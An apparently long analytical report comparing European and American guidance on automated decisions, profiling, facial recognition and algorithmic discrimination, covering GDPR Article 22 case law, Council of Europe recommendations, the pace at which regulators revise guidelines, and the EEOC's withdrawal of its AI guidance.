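| Who explains a score that a lender bought? | The lender that relies on it | The agency too, if its score counts as a decision |
| Must people learn why they received their result? | The text is inconsistent | Yes, under Dun & Bradstreet |
| Can a company rely on trade secrets? | Not as an excuse to refuse information | An authority or court sees the material and decides |
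| When is human review genuine? | When the reviewer can change the result and considers all the relevant data | Not decided in either case |

WP251 is inconsistent about explanations. One passage requires enough information for people to "understand the reasons for the decision". Two pages later, WP251 states that the right of access covers the consequences of the processing, "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", and that people should receive general information about the factors and their overall weight. The Court's ruling is hard to reconcile with the later passage.

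Regulators were stricter than the law allowed in the Dutch tennis case, but here they were more cautious than the Court. Someone in OQ's position could have learned from WP251 that a data broker might fall under Article 22 if its processing met "the relevant threshold", but not whether a credit score met it. Guidelines can therefore leave people with less protection than the statute gives them.

The EDPB does not appear to have published a revision of WP251 as of early December 2026. Companies that consult it still find the 2018 passage on explanations, which mentions neither judgment.

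### When a feed becomes a decision

The EDPB has meanwhile returned to Article 22 in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). It adopted the final version on 17 September 2026, after the public consultation described earlier. One passage concerns recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what each user of a platform sees.

According to the EDPB, "it cannot be excluded" that showing a user specific content may be a decision under Article 22, notably if it can have serious consequences. This is easier to accept after SCHUFA, which gave "decision" a broad meaning. The order of holiday videos in a feed will hardly affect anyone significantly, but a platform that never shows women advertisements for well-paid jobs might, because they lose the chance to apply.

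WP251 had already accepted that targeted advertising can sometimes have a significant effect. The new passage very cautiously extends this idea to the selection of content in general. It acknowledges the risk but doesn't specify how serious the consequences must be. Article 22 can prohibit such a selection even if nobody objects, but someone has to discover the selection before the prohibition can be enforced.

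### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would have made clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would have overridden WP251's strict reading of "necessary", under which a workable alternative rules out automation. The law firm Steptoe expected the package to "significantly alter the EU's approach to automated decision-making".

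Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appear to have dropped the idea early. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) dates from 20 February. In its March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations that had opposed the proposal, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 from the Council's draft.

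On 21 October 2026, the Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, as announced in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers changes on sensitive data, AI training and cookies, but none to Article 22, so the Council's version probably keeps the existing wording.

The European Parliament could still bring back the change to Article 22. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates MEPs on privacy. Parliament had no position in late October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and negotiations between the institutions cannot start without one. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 remains as it was in 2018.

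Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected in June that the Council was trimming the statute and handing "more interpretive power to the same regulators" whose readings had made reform necessary. This criticism partly applies to Article 22, because if its wording stays the same, regulators and courts will go on deciding what "necessary" means. The Commission's alternative would have settled the question, but by weakening the protection.

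### A recruiter who rejects everyone below 40

Suppose a company receives applications for a trainee post from 500 men and 500 women. It buys scores from a supplier, which rates each applicant from 0 to 100 by its own method. The recruiter rejects the 150 men and 240 women who score below 40.

If the software sends the 390 rejections itself, Article 22 applies under both WP251 and SCHUFA, because a computer has made a decision that denies people a job. Under WP251, it also applies if the recruiter selects all the names below 40 and clicks "reject", because the recruiter has no real influence on the result.

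Now suppose the recruiter reads all 390 applications, has the authority to overrule the score, and invites four applicants to an interview. Under WP251, this is probably genuine human involvement, so Article 22 does not apply to the employer's decision. The test depends on the reviewer's authority and actions, not on how often the reviewer disagrees with the score.

SCHUFA points to a different answer. The recruiter still rejected 386 of the 390 low scorers, or 99%, much like the banks that refused loans in "almost all cases". Calculating the score could therefore itself be a decision by the supplier, which would then need an exception. The recruiter could reply that a careful reader reached the same conclusion as the software on the merits. High agreement alone does not prove that the recruiter drew strongly on the score, but the supplier would find it hard to show that the recruiter did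 not.

The CJEU ruled only on credit agencies, so applying the judgment to recruitment is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because the Court's definition of a decision does not depend on credit and recital 71 mentions recruitment. The inference is less certain if the employer calculates the scores itself, because the same company then produces the score and makes the final choice, and the gap in protection that worried the Court does not arise.

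If Article 22 applies, the employer will struggle to find an exception. Applicants can rarely refuse consent freely, for the same reasons regulators gave for employees. The contract exception fits an employer with tens of thousands of applications better than one with 1,000, because a person could read 1,000 applications in 50 hours at three minutes each. Under the Commission's proposal, the fact that a person could read them would no longer have counted against the employer.

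### If the score disadvantages women

In the example, 70% of the men but only 52% of the women reach a score of 40. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.74, below the American four-fifths threshold. Neither WP251 nor SCHUFA contains such a threshold.

The main text of WP251 tells organisations to prevent discrimination "on the basis of special category data", which does not include sex. Only the annex of good practice goes further, recommending regular checks for discrimination based on such data "or otherwise". An employer who checked only for ethnic and religious bias would follow the main text but could miss a difference in how the system treats men and women.

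The CJEU repeated recital 71's list of characteristics, which omits sex. It also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must, among other things, require measures against "discriminatory effects", and it did not tie that requirement to a list of characteristics. This is a good argument that such a law must also cover sex. The ruling does not help the recruiter decide whether the difference between 52% and 70% is too large.

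The principle of fairness applies even if Article 22 does not. WP251 gives the denial of job opportunities as an example of how profiling can be unfair and discriminatory. A woman rejected for a job could rely on this, but the data-protection authority would still have to decide when a difference between groups becomes discrimination. It would probably turn to discrimination law to do so.

If Article 22 applies, she has a right to an explanation, from which she might learn that she would have scored 46 without a two-year gap in her employment. Because women take more career breaks to care for children, she might suspect that the scoring disadvantages women as a group. The explanation would not include how many women the employer rejected, and without that figure she would find indirect discrimination hard to prove.

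A woman whose job application was rejected by computer may have a better case if she does not rely on statistics. If Article 22 applies and the employer has no exception, the rejection was unlawful even if the score treated men and women exactly alike. She does not have to find other rejected women or prove a particular disadvantage. But an employer that loses on this ground can have a person read the applications next time, keep the same score and reject mostly the same women.

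## Council of Europe guidance on big data, policing and profiling

Article 9 of the Council of Europe's modernised Convention 108, *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), gives people a right to learn "the reasoning underlying data processing where the results of such processing are applied" to them, whether a person or a computer makes the final decision. The GDPR may not entitle a rejected job applicant to an explanation of her score if the recruiter who saw it also genuinely read her application. Convention 108 Plus would, because the recruiter applied the score to her.

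### Article 9 and the GDPR

Article 9 of the Convention gives people less protection than the GDPR from solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The GDPR prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies, whereas Article 9 only requires that nobody face one "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It does not specify when the organisation must ask for those views or who must consider them. A bank might argue that it can refuse every weak application by computer and then read the objections of the few people who complain.

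The Convention also has fewer exceptions than the GDPR. An organisation may ignore the person's views only if a law that applies to it authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. Article 9 does not include the GDPR's other two exceptions, for contracts and explicit consent.

Unlike the GDPR, the treaty covers the police, but a state may restrict the rights in Article 9 by law where this is necessary and proportionate for preventing or prosecuting crime. It may not use the same exception to set aside Article 10, which requires organisations to examine the likely impact on people's rights before they start processing data. A police force might therefore lawfully refuse to explain a score to a suspect, but it would still have to examine how scoring is likely to affect people's rights before it starts.

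### A treaty without a common regulator

The Convention applies to companies and police forces only through national law, so each state provides its own sanctions and remedies. No body under the treaty can fine a company or, as the EDPB does, settle a dispute between two national authorities.

The Consultative Committee addresses its guidelines to legislators and organisations that process data, while the Committee of Ministers addresses its recommendations to governments. A company that ignores either kind of text risks a fine only if national law or a national authority has adopted the same position, so the importance of the same passage can vary greatly between countries.

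### Big data and risks to groups

"Big data" usually refers to very large collections of data that software searches for patterns, often to predict what people will do. Neither the GDPR nor the modernised Convention mentions the term. The Consultative Committee covered big data in the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the protection of individuals* (2017). Alessandro Mantelero of the Polytechnic University of Turin drafted the text. Of the 50 members with a vote, Germany and Ireland objected to it, and Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained.

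The guidelines' main addition concerns harm to groups. A bank that refuses everyone from one postcode may handle each customer's data correctly and still harm the whole district. The guidelines therefore require organisations to assess the legal, social and ethical impact of their processing, including its impact on equal treatment, as well as the risk to each person's privacy. *Towards a big data regulation based on social and ethical values* (Mantelero, 2017) describes this assessment as wider than the one data-protection law traditionally requires.

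The guidelines are most specific about procedure. Suitably qualified people should carry out the assessment. The organisation must document it, review it regularly and publish the results, with any secrets in a separate annex that only the supervisory authority may read. Where technically feasible, the organisation should first run its system on a limited amount of data to see whether some variables introduce bias. The committee did not define bias or specify what result would fail the test.

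The passage on ethics committees is weaker. If the assessment shows a high impact on ethical values, the organisation "could" set up a committee or use an existing one. Its members should be independent and competent. Their task is to identify the values at stake, but the guidelines give them no power to stop a project.

Someone who uses such a system to make decisions should be free to depart from its recommendation "on the basis of reasonable arguments". This protects a loan officer whose manager wants her to follow the system every time. It also makes overruling the system harder than following it, because she needs arguments only when she overrules it.

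The most useful provision for a rejected applicant concerns the burden of proof. Where there are indications from which one may presume direct or indirect discrimination, the organisation, which has the figures, should demonstrate that there was none. The applicant still has to find the first indication. The wording is close to that of the Racial Equality Directive, which already shifts the burden this way in civil cases.

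In January 2019 the committee adopted guidelines on AI and data protection, which extend these ideas to the companies that develop AI. Developers should look for hidden bias at every stage, including data collection, and consult independent experts. The committee also warned that staff may rely too heavily on an AI system or be afraid to challenge it. Its most practical advice is for public bodies that buy AI, which have more influence over a supplier before they sign the contract than after. They should require suppliers to be transparent, to assess the impact on human rights beforehand and to watch for harmful effects afterwards.

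### Police files

The Council of Europe's governments wrote sector-specific guidance for the police in 1987. The *Explanatory Memorandum to Recommendation No. R (87) 15* (1987) explains that the 1981 Convention's general principles needed adapting to the requirements of particular sectors. Zuiderveen Borgesius made much the same argument in 2018.

Cannataci and Caruana (2014) report that many of the experts who drafted *Recommendation R (87) 15* brought along police or security officials, who wanted the police to be able to collect data for general purposes. The experts wanted to require a specified purpose, and prevailed after "strenuous negotiations".

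The resulting Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (87) 15* (1987) is more specific than the Convention in several places:

- The police should collect only data they need to prevent a "real danger" or suppress a specific offence, unless national legislation makes an exception.
- They should, as far as possible, keep facts separate from opinions and personal assessments.
- They should consult the supervisory authority before introducing automatic processing that raises questions under the recommendation.
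- They may link their files to files held for other purposes only under a clear legal provision, or with the supervisory body's authorisation for an inquiry into a particular offence.
- When they decide whether to delete data, they should consider matters such as an acquittal, a spent conviction or the person's age.

The recommendation also deals with discrimination, at least indirectly. It says states should prohibit the police from collecting data on people "solely" because of their racial origin, religious convictions, sexual behaviour, political opinions or membership of a lawful organisation. "Solely" has the same weakness as "exclusively" in the Working Party's 2004 opinion on cameras. The recommendation's next sentence is stricter, allowing the police to collect data on these characteristics only if absolutely necessary for a particular inquiry.

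Not every government accepted this. The United Kingdom reserved the right to ignore the provision on racial origin and another on telling people that the police hold data about them. West Germany reserved the same right for the limit to real dangers and specific offences, and Ireland reserved it for the whole text. Switzerland abstained. In 1995 a British minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to lift its reservations (Hansard, 1995).

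The Consultative Committee added a practical guide in 2018. An evaluation had found the 1987 principles still sound, and the Council of Europe's *Newly adopted practical guide on the use of personal data* (2018) describes the guide as explaining what they imply "at an operational level". The guide recommends that a person assess whether the results of predictive analysis are relevant.

### Facial recognition

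The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* (2021) contain separate advice for legislators, developers and the organisations that use the technology. The Consultative Committee wants legislators to set, for each use, a minimum accuracy and a maximum storage period for the photographs. It also wants a democratic debate about live facial recognition in places open to the public, including about a possible moratorium. It says states should prohibit using the technology solely to determine someone's skin colour, ethnic origin, sex or religion, unless a law provides safeguards against discrimination. The committee opposes linking decisions on hiring, insurance or education to software said to read emotions.

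Some of the requirements for police use of live recognition are precise. The law should set criteria for who goes on a watchlist, such as suspicion of a severe offence. The police must show that the time and place justify using the system, and they must put up signs nearby. The system must automatically delete the biometric template of anyone who does not match the watchlist. The police may use the system covertly only when this is strictly necessary to prevent an imminent and substantial risk to public security, and they must document that risk beforehand.

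Developers should find and eliminate differences in accuracy between people of different skin colours, ages and genders, which a low average error rate can hide. Suppose a camera scans 40,000 people from a majority group and 10,000 from a minority, none of whom is on the watchlist. If the system wrongly matches 0.1% of the first group and 0.4% of the second, it produces 40 false alarms in each. The overall error rate is only 0.16%, but the minority makes up a fifth of the crowd and half of the people the police may stop by mistake.

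The committee tells public buyers to assess minimum levels of accuracy before they choose a supplier, but it gives no figure for accuracy or for an acceptable difference between groups. It is clearer about human involvement, saying that operators should play a decisive role. If they merely act on the system's matches, the result may count as a solely automated decision, and someone stopped by the police could then rely on Article 9 to have their views considered.

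The EU counterpart, the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022), was released for consultation in May 2022. When the EDPB (2023) announced the final version, it stressed that police may use the technology only in strict compliance with the Law Enforcement Directive, the binding EU law on police data. National Law Review lists three annexes: a template for assessing how severely a system interferes with people's rights, advice on buying and running a system, and hypothetical scenarios.

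The EDPB's scenarios give police a verdict on particular uses of facial recognition, which the Council of Europe's guidelines do not. According to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*, the EDPB considers it disproportionate to investigate a riot with a database of pictures scraped from the internet. It considers automated border control and the identification of abducted children compatible with EU law.

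### The profiling recommendations of 2010 and 2021

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers first dealt with profiling in *Recommendation CM/Rec(2010)13* (2010). *Profiling and Convention 108+* (2019), an expert report for the Consultative Committee, reviewed developments since then. In November 2021 the Committee of Ministers replaced the 2010 recommendation with *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)8* (2021).

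| Subject | CM/Rec(2010)13 | CM/Rec(2021)8 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Guarantee the principle of non-discrimination (2.1) | Profiling "must not result in discrimination" against individuals, groups or communities (2.6). Organisations provide evidence if there are signs of it (5.6) |
| High-risk profiling | States may require notification or a prior check where there are "special risks" (9.2) | Definition with four examples (1.1), explicit consent if the organisation relies on consent (3.4), regular impact assessments (7.9), optional notification (8.2) |
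| Machine learning | No specific provisions | Documentation from suppliers (3.12), information about the model (5.1), checks on data, accuracy and effects (7.7 to 7.9) |
| Explanations | The "logic" of the processing, at least for automated decisions (5.1) | Reasons that let the person understand a decision or draft decision (5.1 and 5.7) |

The newer text places greater demands on organisations regarding discrimination. It repeats the 2017 guidelines' provision on evidence almost word for word and also includes their passage on the freedom to depart from a system's recommendation. Within four years, governments had thus given political support to ideas that began in a committee's guidelines. However, they only "strongly recommended" the provision on evidence. They also dropped a list from the 2010 preamble that named sex, racial and ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and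 sexual orientation, so the new text is less clear about whom it protects.

Profiling is high-risk if, for example, it significantly affects a person or group, could unduly influence vulnerable people, uses or predicts sensitive data, or affects "a very large number of individuals", for which the governments gave no figure. The recommendation takes the needs of small firms into account, but it does not treat them more leniently for high-risk profiling.

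The 2021 text is looser than the 2010 text on oversight of risky profiling. In 2010 the governments suggested that states could have the supervisory authority check such profiling in advance. In 2021 they suggested that states could require notification, with documents to follow if the authority asks for them. The rule for public bodies is stricter, as they should submit their AI systems to the competent authority for a risk assessment.

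The recommendation's provisions on machine learning are useful to buyers. For example, a bank that buys a credit model should obtain enough documentation from the supplier to check the quality of the data and the algorithm. Developers and users should remove data that could bias the results, and "specific thresholds of accuracy" should be met. The recommendation does not specify these thresholds, so others must set them.

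Another provision of the recommendation could hinder testing for bias. Under it, states should prohibit processing that aims to detect or predict ethnic origin unless the law provides safeguards and the data are strictly necessary. The recommendation does not expressly exempt testing, so a bank that wanted to estimate its applicants' ethnic origin to compare approval rates between groups would need such a law.

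Under the 2021 text, supervisory authorities should also investigate complaints that associations bring on behalf of a group, and cooperate with institutions responsible for equal opportunities. This would help people who never learn that a system has disadvantaged them. But the governments asked less of themselves than they had in 2010. The 2010 text told states to "apply" its principles and ensure that their law and practice reflected them, while the 2021 text tells them to "take into account" the principles.

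### Software that ranks neighbourhoods

Suppose a police force buys software that ranks a city's neighbourhoods by predicted drug crime, then sends more patrols to those at the top. The software learns from the force's records. People commit 200 drug offences a year in each of two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside. Officers patrol Northside more, so they record 40 offences there and 20 in Southside.

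The software ranks Northside first, and the force moves patrols there from Southside. The next year officers record 60 offences in Northside and 10 in Southside. The ratio of recorded offences has risen from 2:1 to 6:1, although the number of offences actually committed in each area has not changed. If most of Northside's residents belong to an ethnic minority, the software has made the police more likely to stop members of that minority.

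The 1987 recommendation covers the use of the records because they contain personal data about suspects and victims. It is less clear whether CM/Rec(2021)8 applies, because it defines profiling as an evaluation of "personal aspects relating to an individual" and the software ranks places. The force's lawyer could argue that a neighbourhood is not an individual. A supervisory authority could reply that the ranking predicts the behaviour of the people who live there, and that the recommendation repeatedly mentions risks to groups. The force would be wise to assume that CM/Rec(2021)8 applies.

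None of these texts directly binds the force. If it followed them all, it would have the following duties:

| Text | Specific duty | Restated principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modernised Convention (once in force) | Examine the likely impact before starting | Strike a fair balance between the interests concerned |
| R(87)15 (1987) | Consult the supervisory authority if the software raises questions under the text, and separate facts from officers' opinions | Store only data that police tasks require |
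| Big data guidelines (2017) | Assess effects on groups, publish the results, and run a small test first if feasible | Respect ethical values and human autonomy |
| Practical guide (2018) | Have a person assess the predictions | Use data only where necessary and proportionate |
| AI guidelines (2019) | Put transparency and monitoring duties into the purchase | Avoid bias |
| CM/Rec(2021)8 | Obtain the supplier's documentation, record how the model was trained, repeat the impact assessment and publish an explanation in plain language | Do not discriminate |
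| Facial recognition guidelines (2021) and EDPB Guidelines 05/2022 | None, unless the force adds facial recognition | None |

CM/Rec(2010)13 no longer applies because the 2021 recommendation replaced it. Under the older text, the police force would mainly have had to consider general data-protection principles, and the supervisory authority might have checked the software in advance.

Despite its age, the 1987 recommendation could still limit which data the force uses. If the supplier proposed improving the predictions with school or welfare records, the force would have to link police files to files held for other purposes. It would need a clear legal provision to do so, because a general ranking is not an inquiry into a particular offence. The recommendation does not clearly stop the force from reusing its own crime records, because the police may use their data for any police purpose,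 including prevention.

The small test is the best chance to discover the problem in Northside. The force could compare the rankings with victims' reports of crimes such as burglary, because these reports depend less on where officers patrol. But the committee does not require this comparison, and a force that only checked whether the software predicted next year's records would find that it performed very well.

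Even a good test does not tell the force how much disparity is acceptable, which is the hardest question. The rule against discrimination is the most important provision here but also the least specific, and no text limits how many more patrols a minority neighbourhood may receive or how many more of its residents the police may stop.

States may weaken some of these duties for the police. CM/Rec(2021)8 allows restrictions on its third, fourth and fifth sections, which include the supplier's documentation and the provision on evidence of discrimination. It does not allow the same restrictions on the ban on discrimination, the repeated impact assessments or the published explanation of the model.

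A Northside resident who wants to know why the police keep stopping him would probably get little from Article 9, because the force applied the ranking to his neighbourhood and could deny applying the result "to him". He would do better to read the published explanation, if there is one, and ask a civil-rights association to complain.

### What states have done with the texts

The best evidence that states use the Council of Europe's guidance concerns its 1987 recommendation. In 2011, Cannataci and Caruana sent a questionnaire to the 47 member states, and 30 answered. They found that most of the recommendation's provisions had led to national rules or influenced them. States generally prohibited the police from collecting data on people solely because of sensitive characteristics, and nearly all had rules on how long the police could store data.

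States implemented other provisions less fully. Fewer than half obliged the police to give reasons for refusing someone access to their own data. Ten showed no evidence of close attention to the principle on regular quality checks. Such checks would matter a good deal to a police force that trains software on its old records.

The survey answers came from authorities and ministries, and the researchers had not yet confirmed them by fieldwork. Officials could easily cite the law but often knew little about what the police did, and audits of police data seemed uncommon. The survey is therefore a good source on statutes but a poor one on police practice. One of the few figures on practice comes from the United Kingdom, where the data protection authority had examined 1,100 complaints about police forces since 2005 and found that 273 involved a breach.

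Governments had reasons to follow the recommendation besides finding it persuasive. The Schengen Agreement on open borders and the convention that set up Europol, the EU's police agency, both refer to it, and countries that wanted to join the EU came under pressure to comply. Cannataci and Caruana doubt that "soft law", the usual term for non-binding texts, still describes it. If they are right, its success is weaker evidence that guidelines work on their own than that they work when a binding treaty later takes them up.

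The European Court of Human Rights has also used the recommendation. In *S. and Marper*, the 2008 case on fingerprints and DNA, the court referred to the principle on deleting police data when explaining what safeguards national law should contain. In a later judgment on telephone interception in Russia, it reproduced the recommendation among the relevant international materials. This is weaker evidence of influence because the court lists many such texts.

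There is less evidence of the newer guidance's effects. The Council of Europe's governments cited the big data guidelines and the 2010 profiling recommendation as background in a later text of their own. The citation is evidence that officials in Strasbourg read both documents, but not that a bank or police force has changed a system because of them.

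## Whether guidelines are kept up to date and followed

Guidelines keep up with technology better than statutes do only if regulators revise them, and they protect people only if organisations follow them. European regulators can finish a guideline in a few months, but most of those described so far stayed unchanged for more than ten years.

### How often regulators revise their guidelines

The table shows the gap between one general text on a subject and the next, with three laws at the end for comparison.

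| Subject | Earlier text | Next general text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Working Party opinion, 2004 | EDPB guidelines, first version 2019 | 15 years |
| Employment | Working Party opinion, 2001 | Working Party opinion, 2017 | 16 years |
| Profiling (Council of Europe) | Recommendation, 2010 | Recommendation, 2021 | 11 years |
| Automated decisions | WP251, final version February 2018 | None by early December 2026 | Almost 9 years so far |
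| EU data-protection law | Directive, 1995 | GDPR, 2016 | 21 years |
| Convention 108 | Treaty, 1981 | Amending protocol, 2018 | 37 years |
| AI Act | Regulation, 2024 | Amending regulation, 2026 | 2 years |

Regulators issued new guidance on these subjects sooner than legislatures rewrote data-protection law, but still slowly for texts that are supposed to keep up with technology. Smartphones, cheap internet cameras and commercial facial recognition all arrived between the 2004 opinion on cameras and the 2019 guidelines. The EU amended the AI Act sooner after adopting it than any regulator in the table revised a guideline, but that case was unusual because legislators wanted to postpone duties that were about to apply.

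Zuiderveen Borgesius wants guidelines that change while the statute stays the same, but these three changed after the law did, which is a bigger problem for the argument. The Working Party wrote its 2017 opinion on work a year after the EU adopted the GDPR. The EDPB published its camera guidelines a year after the GDPR began to apply, and the Council of Europe's governments replaced their profiling recommendation three years after the protocol to Convention 108. Neither the GDPR's article on automated decisions nor WP251 has changed.

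The guidelines on consent are an exception. In May 2020 the EDPB replaced the Working Party's April 2018 version, although the GDPR had not changed. It mainly wanted to clarify that scrolling down a web page is not consent, and that websites cannot obtain valid consent through cookie walls. It left most of the text unchanged, which may be why it could issue the new version so soon.

### How long a guideline takes to write

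Once regulators decide to write a guideline, they are much faster than a legislature that writes a new law:

| Text | Draft or proposal | Adoption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on automated decisions (WP251) | October 2017 | February 2018 | 4 months |
| Guidelines on cameras | July 2019 | January 2020 | 6 months |
| Guidelines on the Digital Services Act | September 2025 | September 2026 | 12 months |
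| Guidelines on blockchain | April 2025 | July 2026 | 15 months |
| GDPR | January 2012 | April 2016 | 51 months |
| AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 months |
| Amendment to the AI Act | November 2025 | 2026 | About a year or less |

The figures are only roughly comparable because they leave out the work regulators did before publishing a draft and the work the Commission did before proposing a law. Even so, the slowest of these guidelines took less than half as long as the AI Act.

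As the last row shows, a narrow amendment to a statute can be about as quick as a guideline, at least when governments agree that it is urgent. The speed advantage of guidelines is therefore larger when the alternative is a whole new law than when a legislature would only have to change a few articles.

### Generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images or sound, and developers train it on huge amounts of material, much of it copied from websites. It became a mass product with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is a good test of how fast regulators respond to new technology.

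Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the world's largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2024 it asked the EDPB for an opinion, wanting an answer that would apply across Europe and arrive "in a timely manner" (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) came on 17 December, less than four months later. Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data* lists the opinion's four subjects: when an AI model counts as anonymous, whether developers can rely on legitimate interest, what people can reasonably expect, and what follows if a developer trained the model unlawfully.

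The speed is partly due to a deadline in the GDPR. Article 64 gives the EDPB eight weeks to issue an opinion of this kind, and six more if the subject is complex. Guidelines have no such deadline. A legislature that wants quick guidance on AI discrimination could easily set a similar one.

The opinion gives little guidance on discrimination, however. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the EDPB excluded special categories of data, automated decisions, profiling and impact assessments from the opinion. A bank worried that its credit model discriminates would need guidance on all four.

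Guidance on copying data from websites, known as web scraping, took much longer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) date from 7 July 2026, more than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, and they are only a first version. The public could comment from 8 July to 30 October (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). In October the EDPB added a four-page summary, which addresses the developer as "you" and leaves out the legal reasoning of the 22-page text.

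Under the draft, developers should define in advance what they want to collect, skip websites that clearly oppose scraping, filter out certain kinds of data, and delete or anonymise personal data as soon as possible. The draft covers only private organisations and only data from outside sources.

The draft's executive summary does not mention discrimination, although a developer's choice of websites can affect whether an AI discriminates. A developer that skips forums where members of a religious minority discuss their faith will collect less sensitive data, but also less text by that minority. Leaving people out of the data is one way AI comes to discriminate. The EDPB could still address this in the final version.

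If that version takes as long as the guidelines on the Digital Services Act did, it will appear in July 2027. A draft is useful before then because a careful company will take it as a warning of what regulators expect. But the consultation on the Digital Services Act led to substantive changes, so a developer that rebuilds its process around the draft may have to do so again.

### Why revision lags

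The GDPR requires the EDPB to review how its guidelines work in practice but does not set how often. New subjects tend to come first, because a regulator faces no consequences for leaving an old text in place but will hear complaints from companies, journalists and politicians if it ignores a new technology. According to Rijo, the EDPB finished its blockchain guidelines and opened consultations on scraping and anonymisation at the same meeting in July 2026.

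The national staff who draft the EDPB's guidelines also have other work, because their authorities must handle complaints. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Irish authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, but concluded 11,734.

Other authorities describe similar pressure in *GDPR in practice* (2024), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The agency held 70 interviews with representatives of authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023, according to Riehle's *GDPR in Practice* (2024). Most authorities face many complaints, a growing workload and a shortage of staff and money, according to FRA's summary of the results, *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*. Officials have an obvious reason to call their own budgets too small. The Irish caseload suggests that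 they are not just arguing for more money, though that evidence comes from one country and a later year.

A regulator may also wait to update its guidelines because the law is unsettled. The Court of Justice decided SCHUFA in December 2023 and Dun & Bradstreet Austria in February 2025, and the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in November 2025. An authority that revised WP251 after the first judgment would have had to revise it again after the second, and might have had to start over if the Commission's proposal had been adopted.

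The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has a reasonable excuse for not rewriting all of WP251, but a weaker one for leaving a passage that contradicts a judgment without a note beside it. When a federal court struck down parts of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidance on workplace harassment, the EEOC marked those parts in the text because it could not yet withdraw the document. The EDPB could quickly do the same with WP251.

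### How quickly American guidance disappeared

If regulators can easily change a text, they can also easily withdraw it. On Thursday 23 January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to review the previous administration's AI policies. By the following Monday, the EEOC had removed its AI documents from its website, according to *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025).

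The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed its May 2023 document on hiring tools after twenty months. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) lists two other removed documents: a 2022 text on how AI tools can screen out people with disabilities and a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable devices. The Department of Labor also removed guidance, including advice to employers on auditing AI tools for biased results. The National Law Review later found that links to the EEOC's texts led to error pages.

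Withdrawing the guidance did not change the statutes. Joseph Lockinger, a lawyer at Cooley who represents employers, told Cullen that the guidance had "largely just said" that existing law applies to AI. On that view, employers lost very little. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to represent employers, disagreed. He said businesses rely on informal guidance when they write their policies, especially on questions courts have not yet addressed. Another employers' lawyer, Adam Forman, advised companies to keep consulting the withdrawn documents. Companies can still use them to learn how to test a hiring tool, but they can no longer rely on them to predict what the agency will do if the tool fails.

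How quickly the EEOC could change or withdraw each text depended on how it had adopted it. The chair had approved the 2023 AI document, and it disappeared within a week of a new acting chair taking over. The agency's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028, which made employers' use of AI a priority, could be changed only by a vote of the commissioners, and there were too few of them for a quorum. The April 2024 guidance on harassment also stayed until the agency had a quorum again. Boyle (2026) reports in *Federal* that the commissioners rescinded it by two votes to one in January 2026. The former chair, Charlotte Burrows, complained to the ABA Journal that the public had received no notice or chance to comment.

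The 1978 guidelines with the four-fifths rule have lasted longest, because they are in the federal code and the EEOC can remove them only through rulemaking. But on 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The American term "disparate impact" means roughly what European law calls indirect discrimination.

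The opinion's main argument is that the guidelines push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others in a promotion exam. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination. The worry is real, since the bank in the earlier example could also raise its ratio by refusing four more people from the first group.

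The opinion's remedy goes far beyond that worry, however. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that an employer's tests are related to the job, and would allow disparate-impact liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices. According to the Justice Department, employers could use aptitude tests or criminal-background checks if they show that these are reasonable or useful, or that they serve a valid business purpose. The 1978 guidelines required much stronger evidence that a test with an adverse impact measures what the job demands. Applicants would have considerably less protection, without a vote in Congress.

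Several steps followed:

- In early July the EEOC announced two rulemakings, one to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines and one to rescind the duty to keep records. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026) stresses that existing requirements apply until the agency completes them.
- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates hiring by the federal government, deleted references to the guidelines from its own rules and invited comments for 60 days. The change took effect on 31 July and matters little to private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.
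- The EEOC sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

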